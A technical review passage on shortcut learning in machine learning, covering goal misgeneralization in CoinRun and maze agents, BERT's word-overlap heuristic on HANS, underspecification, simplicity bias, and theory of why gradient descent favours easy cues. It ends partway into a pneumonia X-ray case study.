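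The training levels also fit a third rule besides "get the coin" and "go right", which was "reach the wall at the end of the level". The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether there was a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to keep going right, two rules that the training levels had never separated.

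In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then faced a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured "yellow" over "line", so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

### When the core feature predicts better and the model uses the cue anyway

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it used a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. That rule gives the wrong answer for a pair like "The nurse thanked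 the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse".

In MNLI the word-overlap rule gives the right answer on 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and the wrong answer on 261, so it is right about 89% of the time. Sentence structure, meaning who did what to whom, is a better guide. To find out which of the two a model used, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. It covers three versions of the rule, which apply when the hypothesis consists of

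- any words from the premise, in any order;
- an unbroken run of words from the premise;
- a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as the clause after "if".

For each version of the rule, the researchers generated 5,000 pairs on which it gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. A model that follows the rule should score near 100% on the first set and near 0% on the second.

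McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. On the half of the test pairs where the rule fails, accuracy was mostly below 10%, with chance at 50%. Paid annotators did about as well on that half, where the right answer is "not entailed" (77%), as on the half where it is "entailed" (75%), so the pairs were not simply harder. Three linguists averaged 97%.

One of the four models was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on MNLI. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Yet separate research had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. So BERT probably had access to the core feature but didn't use it for this task.

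This is partly because exceptions are rare. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule are about one in 1,500 of the training set. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those with a second cue ("negation only in the premise means contradiction") and keep the overlap rule. At the same rate, MNLI's held-out set of 9,815 pairs would contain six or seven exceptions, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

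Other results are harder to explain by rarity. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Although only the cheese now marked the reward perfectly, the agent kept using location until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

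These results are puzzling because ordinary training is supposed to search for the rule with the lowest average loss. A rule based on the core feature would have had a lower loss than one based on the cue, so the loss alone can't explain why the model learned the cue. The explanation has to involve how training searches, particularly which features it picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because it is rewarded more often, as collecting keys is. The tendency to learn simpler features is usually called simplicity bias.

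### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline (everything from the data to the finished model) underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. This does no harm if all those models also behave alike in use, but D'Amour and colleagues argue that they often don't.

D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic forecast as their simplest example. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.45 with D = 4 days equally well. But in the model, the first epidemic would peak with about 30% of the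 population infected at once, and the second with about 12%. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found two equally good fits whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The fit they got depended on the value of D at which the search started.

Nobody can write down the full set of equally good models for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained the same pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. After checking that the resulting models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, they compared them on stress tests, which are test sets designed to probe a particular behaviour.

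Fifty image classifiers trained on ImageNet in this way had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points. On average, two of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. ObjectNet shows objects from 113 of the ImageNet classes in unusual settings and positions. Two classifiers disagreed on an average of 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of the ordinary test images from the same classes.

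The choice of seed explains little of the total fall, though. Mean accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7%, so the typical classifier lost 56 points, and changing the seed moved that by a few points in either direction. On ObjectNet the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, which fits the earlier finding that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy closely on many natural shifts. D'Amour and colleagues reasonably describe their method as conservative, because changing the seed produces only some of the models the pipeline could have returned. This also means that most of the fall on pixelated images could have any of several causes.

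In genetics, several rules can naturally fit the training data about equally well. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants are so closely correlated with their neighbours that researchers group them in clusters and use one variant from each, which may not be the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. The scores did about equally well on British participants in a large health database but varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. A score's performance in the first group hardly predicted its performance in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

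### A hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same copy of BERT on MNLI 100 times separately and tested each resulting model on HANS. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. The HANS rows below cover only pairs on which the word-overlap rules give the wrong answer, and chance accuracy on them is 50%.

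| Test pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, any words in any order | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – of these, passive premises | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 3% | 13% | 24% |

These models had indistinguishable MNLI scores, but on the swapped sentences some runs always followed the overlap rule, while at least one was right about two thirds of the time. McCoy and colleagues think that training can stop at many points with equally low loss, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that analysis, the runs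 that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and the runs that failed lay in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

The bottom rows of the table suggest that the choice of rule was not purely accidental. Every run failed on passives and did badly on the other two versions of the rule. Even in the first category, the best run was barely better than chance. So the seed greatly affected how strongly a model relied on one cue, but all 100 runs tended strongly to rely on cues of this kind.

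D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation for a different cue. They trained BERT from scratch five times, then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the 100 models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

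### Rival to the shortcut explanation, or its precondition?

Underspecification and shortcut learning are mostly complementary explanations, although D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a distinct failure mode. A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned, and underspecification is a property of the procedure that produced the model. The CoinRun agent learned a shortcut, and it could do so without losing any reward because its training levels were underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues draw this connection when they say that shortcut learning in language models can be a symptom of ambiguity in the specification. Geirhos and colleagues had made much the same argument with their example of stars and moons.

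But underspecification and shortcut learning can each occur without the other. In the simplified Coloured MNIST, one rule is clearly best on the training distribution, so the task is not underspecified, yet the model learns a shortcut. The epidemic forecast is underspecified and goes wrong without any surface cue.

Underspecification is a precondition for shortcut learning in a narrower range of cases, but probably a common one. Suppose the core features are enough to predict the label, and training finds a model that is close to the best possible on the training distribution. Then the model can only have learned a shortcut if relying on it barely worsens performance there. The shortcut may use a cue that predicts the label as well as the core features do, or slightly worse. On MNLI, getting every exception to the overlap rule wrong lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, which is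 negligible in practice, since the 100 runs of BERT differed from one another by 1.2 points. The agent that kept going to the corner of the maze is different, because there the cue had become visibly worse.

Even where underspecification is a precondition, it explains only why training could return a shortcut, not why it did. Langosco and colleagues report that the CoinRun agents' behaviour was consistent across random seeds. If the choice between equally good rules were random, some agents would have gone for the coin, so something in the learning process favoured "go right".

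A defect shared by identically trained models across random seeds does not prove that the data favoured the wrong rule. The data did favour the wrong rule in Coloured MNIST, but the CoinRun agents shared a defect even though their data favoured neither rule.

### What data could settle the rule

The direct remedy is to train on examples where the competing rules disagree, and a few may be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more random levels helped further. The exceptions don't have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level and then handled coins placed anywhere.

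The same approach worked for HANS. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and excluded the actual test pairs. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so can't represent the right rule for some pairs. BERT's accuracy on MNLI didn't fall (84.4%, up from 84.1%). This is good evidence that BERT had been able to represent a better rule all along.

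However, added examples can only distinguish between rules that give different answers on them. In a follow-up test, McCoy and colleagues left out the templates for passive sentences whose correct label is "entailment" but kept passives for which it isn't. BERT then got 0% on the withheld kind. It had probably replaced the old surface cue with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

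Adding exceptions also requires someone to suspect the cue first. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that many data sets already contain information about where each example came from, which developers discard. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training sets, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. This difference shows that colour is an unstable cue, but it disappears when developers pool and shuffle the images, as is standard practice. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method they propose, depends on keeping the sources separate.

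Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can adapt to a very wide range of shifts. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of variables linked by arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. A shift changes one or more variables, each by a fixed rule that depends on no other variable, for example by turning every image red or by swapping red and green. A shift can also apply several such changes at random with set probabilities. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best possible under the shift.

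They proved that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its decisions across these shifts are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact when δ = 0. For small δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

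The proof works by finding the shifts at which the best decision changes. For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without any useful information, and Y is 1 with some unknown probability p greater than ½. A shift then forces Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so Y is 1 with probability (1 − q)p. The best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this probability falls to ½. If an optimal agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8. Repeating this while forcing another variable X to different values shows whether X affects Y.

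Richens and Everitt note that even complete knowledge of the joint distribution of X and Y does not in general determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. So a fully adaptive agent can't in general learn what it needs from a single training distribution, however many examples it sees. It needs data from different conditions, or assumptions that rule out the other causal explanations.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

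- The agent's decision must not influence the part of the environment that determines its utility. Classifying images satisfies this, but playing CoinRun doesn't. (*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation", that is, without this restriction.)
- The best decision must depend on the distribution, or there would be nothing to adapt to.
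- Every variable takes finitely many values, and the result excludes certain finely balanced environments.
- The agent must know which shift has occurred and do well under all of them, including ones that would never happen in practice.

The last assumption sets a much higher standard than most people mean by "robust". In the simplified Coloured MNIST, swapping red and green reduces the agreement between colour and label from 90% to 10%. An agent that knew about the swap would reverse its reading of the colours and be right 90% of the time. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so by this measure it has a regret of 15 points, even though it is the rule the data set's designers wanted. A classifier can therefore handle the shifts its users care about without a full causal model, provided its training data contained enough exceptions to the cues that those shifts would make unreliable.

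## Why gradient descent favours easier features

Training can settle on a shortcut even when another rule has a lower loss, as it did with the maze agent that kept heading for the corner. The likely reason is gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. It starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small batch of examples at a time. A feature that lowers the loss quickly therefore shapes the network early, and may leave little error from which to learn other features.

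### Digits stacked on photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built images with two features that each predicted the label. Each image was a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class might pair the digit 0 with cars and the other class the digit 1 with trucks, so a network could learn to tell the classes apart using either half of the image.

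After training, the researchers randomised one half at a time, so that it carried no information about the label. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). When they randomised the digits, the AUC of a ResNet50 fell from 1.0 to 0.5. When they randomised the photographs, it stayed at 1.0. A network that used both halves would have scored above 0.5 without the digits, so the ResNet50 relied entirely on the digits, as did three other architectures.

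Shah and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of simplicity bias, the preference for simple models that other researchers had proposed to explain why neural networks generalise so well. They complain that "simplicity" remained vague. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) lists several definitions: Shah and colleagues count the straight segments needed to separate the classes, while others use the size of the smallest network that can learn a feature, or the feature's size and position in the image. An independent measure is necessary because otherwise "simple" just means "whatever the network learned". For the stacked images, a linear model's accuracy is a convenient measure. It is 99.9% on the digits alone and 68.9% on the photographs alone.

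Longer training doesn't seem to improve OOD accuracy. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the stacking experiment and found that OOD accuracy did not rise late in training. It also found some evidence that once the simple features are enough to fit the training set, the network loses even the traces of other features that its random starting weights contained.

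The networks in these experiments could ignore the photographs without losing training accuracy, because the digits always predicted the label. The experiments therefore explain why a network chooses one of two rules that fit the training data equally well, as in CoinRun, but not why it would use a cue that is sometimes wrong.

### Geometric skew: the exceptions are cheap to fit

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which a classifier has no need of the cue. Their "easy-to-learn" tasks meet five conditions:

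- The core features predict the label perfectly.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and in use.
- Within each class, the cue is independent of the core features.
- In training, the cue takes only two values, +B and −B.
- The core features and the cue occupy separate parts of the input.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation for the failure. The first excludes cases like the coloured digits, where colour adds accuracy that shape can't provide. Linear classifiers can also solve the tasks from the core features alone, so the cue's advantage doesn't come from needing a simpler boundary.

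Gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges to the max-margin classifier, given unlimited time, if a linear boundary can separate the classes. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, and the margin of an example is y(w·x + b), where the label y is +1 or −1. A positive margin means a right answer. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their length ‖w‖, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

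In the simplest easy-to-learn task, the core feature equals y and the cue equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. There are then only four distinct points, and the classifier must satisfy

w_core + B·w_cue ≥ 1 and w_core − B·w_cue ≥ 1.

The smallest solution is w_core = 1 and w_cue = 0. Any weight on the cue helps with one group but hurts the other, so w_core would have to grow to compensate. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the cue no weight here, even if p is 0.99.

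Nagarajan and colleagues converted MNIST digits into enough random features for a linear boundary to separate low digits from high ones, then added a two-valued cue. When they reversed the cue in the test, the max-margin classifier did worse the more closely the cue had matched the label in training.

Real examples vary in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images requires larger weights. They suspect, but do not prove, that this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. Since exceptions to the cue are few, a classifier can fit them with smaller weights on the core features than it would need to fit the whole set, a difference called the geometric skew. It can therefore use the cue for the majority and small core weights for the exceptions, which keeps its total weights smaller than if it fitted everything from the core features.

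Suppose a classifier for bobcats and coyotes receives a tail score, positive for bobcats and negative for coyotes, and a boulder cue of +1 or −1. Among the pictures where the boulder cue agrees with the label, the weakest tail score has a magnitude of 0.5. In the few pictures where they disagree, the tail happens to be clear, and its score has a magnitude of at least 5.

- With the tail score alone, the classifier needs a weight of 2 to give the hardest picture a margin of 1.
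- With weights of 0.4 on the tail score and 0.8 on the boulder, the hardest ordinary picture gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1, and the exceptions get at least 0.4 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.2. The length of these weights is only 0.89.

The max-margin classifier is the second one, which is right on every training picture, including the exceptions. But if a picture has a faint tail and the boulder is on the wrong side, the margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier misclassifies it.

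Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the weight of the cue. Let κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, where w_min is the smallest set of core weights that fits the exceptions and w_all the smallest that fits everything. With B = 1, and leaving out small correction terms,

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_cue ≤ 1/κ − 1.

Reversing the cue lowers an example's margin by 2·w_cue, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified once w_cue exceeds 0.5. The lower bound guarantees this when κ is below 1/16. As exceptions become more common, κ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w_cue towards 0. Between these extremes, the bounds are loose. In the bobcat example, where κ is 0.1, they only place w_cue between about 0.37 and 9.

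The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues also use its reasoning to interpret neural network failures. In one experiment, they added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour correlated with the class only in training. A ResNet lost at least about 10 points of accuracy when that correlation disappeared. In another, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. The tint had no correlation with the label, so an audit that looked for one would have found nothing. The researchers attribute the fall to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

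### Statistical skew: gradient descent stops too soon

Geometric skew concerns the classifier that training would reach after unlimited time. Real training stops earlier, which can leave weight on the cue even in the four-point task, where the max-margin classifier gives it no weight.

At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so they pull on the weights about equally. The average pull on the cue's weight is pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B, which is zero for an uninformative cue and close to B for a nearly perfect one. The cue gains weight in these first steps. Later, as the margins grow, the gradients shrink and the remaining corrections become slower and slower.

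With B = 1, weights that start at zero and a loss of e^(−margin), the four-point task has an exact solution in continuous time:

w_core = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_cue = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)/(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The cue's weight rises towards ½ ln[p/(1 − p)] and never falls. Its relative influence declines only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly like ln t, where t is training time. With p = 0.95, training a thousand times longer, from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, cuts the ratio of cue weight to core weight from 0.24 to 0.11.

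This classifier still gets all four training points right, including the exceptions. It fails when the cue points the wrong way and the core feature is sufficiently weaker than in training, which at t = 1,000 means below 0.24 of its training strength.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a version for every easy-to-learn task without geometric skew. Up to constant factors, the cue's contribution to the output, divided by that of the core features, lies between

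ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln t.

Both bounds are zero when p = 0.5 and increase with p.

To separate the effect of statistical skew from that of geometric skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each training image, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue opposing it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change which examples exist or how hard they are to fit, so they add statistical skew but no geometric skew. The researchers measured reliance on the cue by changing both its strength and its correlation with the label at test time. Networks trained on the 10-to-1 set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

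The account is close to complete for linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks, because these classifiers don't rely on the cue if neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes in other tasks, and they stress that even on simple tasks models can fail in more than one way.

### Gradient starvation and availability

With logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.007 at margin 5. If a cue quickly gives most examples a large margin, those examples nearly stop contributing to the gradient, even though they also contain the core feature. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) call this gradient starvation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* summarises their work as finding that adopting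 simple features early harms the later learning of more complex and more informative ones.

Gradient starvation can be nearly total for the stacked digits, because the cue has no exceptions there. Where exceptions exist, relying on the cue gives them negative margins, so their gradients grow as those of the other examples shrink. The network can respond by learning the core feature or by memorising the exceptions, and starvation alone doesn't determine which.

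How early a network learns a feature depends on both the feature's predictivity and its availability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) used these two properties to study shortcuts. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a learner can extract it from the input. In the stacked images, digits and photographs had nearly the same predictivity, but the digits were far more available. Because both properties matter, a network may rely on a cue that is right 95% of the time instead of a core feature that is always right but harder to extract.

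Bombari and Mondelli varied availability more or less by itself, using CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks with the background as the cue. Backgrounds such as a blue sea vary in only a few ways, so most of their variance lies in a few directions. The researchers whitened the backgrounds, which means they spread the variance more evenly across directions. This makes a pattern harder to learn without necessarily removing its information. The more they whitened the background, the less their regression models relied on it.

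### A proof for the XOR problem

Most of the proofs so far concern linear classifiers, which cannot learn new features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can. Its inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is the cue, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise. A network must combine two coordinates to compute the core feature but needs only one to use the cue.

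The network has two layers of weights and trains both by SGD on logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to d when there is no cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that with a strong enough cue it doesn't. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a large constant C, the trained network satisfies

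accuracy where cue and label agree ≥ 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy where they disagree ≤ d^(−C).

As d grows, the network comes to follow the cue almost everywhere, so its error approaches 0% on the majority and 100% on the minority.

The proof divides training into phases. In a very short first phase, the signs of the weights line up so that the cue can grow. The cue and the core feature then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the cue has a large head start because the initial push on the core feature is smaller by a factor of about √d. In the last and longest phase, the cue already gives most examples large margins, so their gradients shrink and the core feature almost stops growing. This closely resembles gradient starvation, and the proof shows that it follows from the training procedure in this setting.

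The theorem assumes a wide enough network, small initial weights and large batches. More importantly, it assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must vanish as d grows. It covers only training for about as long as XOR would take without a cue, so it doesn't rule out success with longer training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that a network can learn the harder feature as well as the easier cue, if exceptions to the cue are common enough. With 100 coordinates and a sufficiently large λ, several neurons learned the core XOR feature after about 500 steps, and the network then classified both groups correctly. It retained the cue, with some neurons specialising in it and others in the core feature. This separation would help explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a cue.

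They also analyse an idealised single neuron in which the core feature grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ].

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Rare exceptions would then delay the core feature rather than prevent it, with the delay growing nearly 30-fold as exceptions fall from 10% to 0.1% of examples. There is still no full proof for constant λ.

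### Regularisation can increase reliance on the cue

Regularisation is any measure that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form, ridge regularisation, adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average loss, where λ now stands for the penalty's strength. Bombari and Mondelli study how this penalty affects a linear regression in which the target depends only on the core features and noise, while the cue is correlated with those features. To measure the model's reliance on the cue, they replace an input's core features with those of an unrelated input, keep its cue, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original target. This covariance is zero if the output doesn't depend on the cue.

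With enough data and no penalty, ordinary regression has an expected reliance on the cue of zero, because it recovers the true weights apart from an error due to noise that isn't systematically related to the cue. A penalty changes this because it penalises two moderate weights on correlated features less than one large weight.

Suppose core feature and cue both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the target equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the weights are:

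| Penalty λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

As the penalty λ increases, reliance on the cue first rises, then falls because a very strong penalty suppresses the use of every feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this pattern holds in high dimensions if the core features are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. Given enough data, the λ that minimises in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Developers who choose λ by held-out accuracy, as is normal, will therefore get a model that relies on the cue to some extent.

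Removing the penalty may not solve the problem in large models. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with fixed random features and far more parameters than training examples behaves like a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The implied penalty depends on the model's nonlinearity and shrinks with more data. In their experiments, two-layer networks with almost no penalty also still clearly relied on the cue, but the proof doesn't cover networks that learn their features.

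### Is the loss function to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blame the loss function. Cross-entropy, the general form of logistic loss, never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every example correctly. This pushes a linear classifier towards the max-margin solution. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* summarises their argument as a claim that max-margin classification inevitably leads to the use of surface cues. Puli, Zhang and colleagues propose a loss that favours equal margins on all examples. This would work in the four-point task because the margins w_core + B·w_cue and w_core − B·w_cue are equal only if w_cue is zero.

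In the tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious cue when there is no geometric skew, so reliance on the cue is not inevitable. But real data often seem to have such a skew, and the preference for large margins then favours the cue.

Puli and colleagues also speculated that a large learning rate, which makes gradient descent take larger steps, might protect against shortcuts by making margins more equal. As evidence, they reported that the average losses on ordinary examples and on exceptions were closer together under large learning rates. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested this on two data sets of digits and found the reverse, although the difference was small on one of them. This counts against their explanation of how large learning rates might help, but it doesn't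 refute the broader claim about cross-entropy.

### Large learning rates

The same paper's main finding is that large learning rates do reduce reliance on surface cues. Most networks were trained until they fitted the training set perfectly, then tested on data in which the cue carried no information about the label. Accuracy rose with the learning rate across several data sets and architectures, up to the point where training became unstable. On coloured digits with 2.5% exceptions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet18 and 31 for a ResNet50.

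In the proposed mechanism, the network again follows the cue early in training. Large steps quickly inflate its outputs, making it very confident even on the exceptions, which it gets wrong. Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions, and the cue gives ordinary examples a margin of m and exceptions a margin of −m. At m = 1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total logistic loss. At m = 5, they account for 95%. Training then behaves almost as if the data set consisted of exceptions, which strongly pushes the network away from using the cue. With small steps, the network can keep using the cue and memorise the exceptions.

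Across training runs, final accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions. This is only a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that it is far from a complete explanation. The mechanism also requires exceptions, so it cannot operate on data like the original stacked images, in which digit and label always agree.

The strength of gradient descent's simplicity bias can therefore vary greatly with settings that developers usually choose for other reasons, so generalising from a network trained with a single learning rate is risky. Combining settings makes generalising harder still. In the learning-rate experiments, adding a penalty on the weights to a large learning rate could improve results, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's regression a moderate penalty increased reliance on the cue.

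### Built cues and natural images

In most of these experiments, researchers insert a single cue into the data. They know in advance where the cue is, how often it fails and that it is easier to learn than the core feature. Ordinary photographs may contain many cues of different strengths, and researchers have no agreed way to rank them by ease of learning. A proof that SGD learns one coordinate before the product of two doesn't establish whether grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

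The learning-rate experiments went somewhat further by using the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, showed that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on the background. The paper presents this as strong evidence that large learning rates improve ordinary test accuracy partly by countering hidden cues. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had established which backgrounds were misleading, and it doesn't measure how much the cues had reduced accuracy.

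## Testing whether a model relies on a surface cue

Accuracy on ordinary test images can't establish whether a model relies on a surface cue, because the cue and the core feature usually agree there. Researchers therefore separate the two, in one of three ways. For a classifier that may identify bobcats by a boulder, the tests would be:

1. Change only the cue. Erase the boulder, leave the bobcat alone, and compare the outputs. If the output changes, and similar edits elsewhere in the picture have less effect, the model responds to the boulder. If the answer stays the same, the model may still use the boulder, because the tail may have been enough in that picture.
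2. Supply only the cue. Cut out the bobcat and keep the boulder. If the model still answers "bobcat", the cue is enough to produce the answer. Some researchers train a new model on the cue alone instead. Its success proves that the data contain a usable cue, but not that the original model uses it.
3. Put the cue and the core feature in conflict. Paste a coyote in front of the boulder and count how often the model answers "bobcat". The count indicates which feature wins at the strengths presented. HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which word overlap often gives the wrong answer, is a test of this kind.

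These tests can give different results for the same model. The earlier linear classifier computes 0.4 × tail score + 0.8 × boulder cue and outputs "bobcat" if the sum is positive. Erasing the boulder from a bobcat picture (setting the cue to 0) never changes the output, because the tail term alone is positive. When the boulder is the only cue, the classifier outputs "bobcat" every time. When the two cues conflict, the boulder determines the output if the tail is faint, but not if it is clear. Someone who ran only the erasure test might conclude that the classifier doesn't use the boulder.

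### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The images labelled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

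The hospital was an easy cue to detect. A network trained to identify an X-ray's hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were especially informative.

The hospital also strongly predicted the label. Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and got an AUC of 0.861. This ranking does well because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of those pairs the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH.

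None of this proves that a pneumonia detector uses the hospital. Better evidence comes from testing each detector within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help. These are the AUCs:

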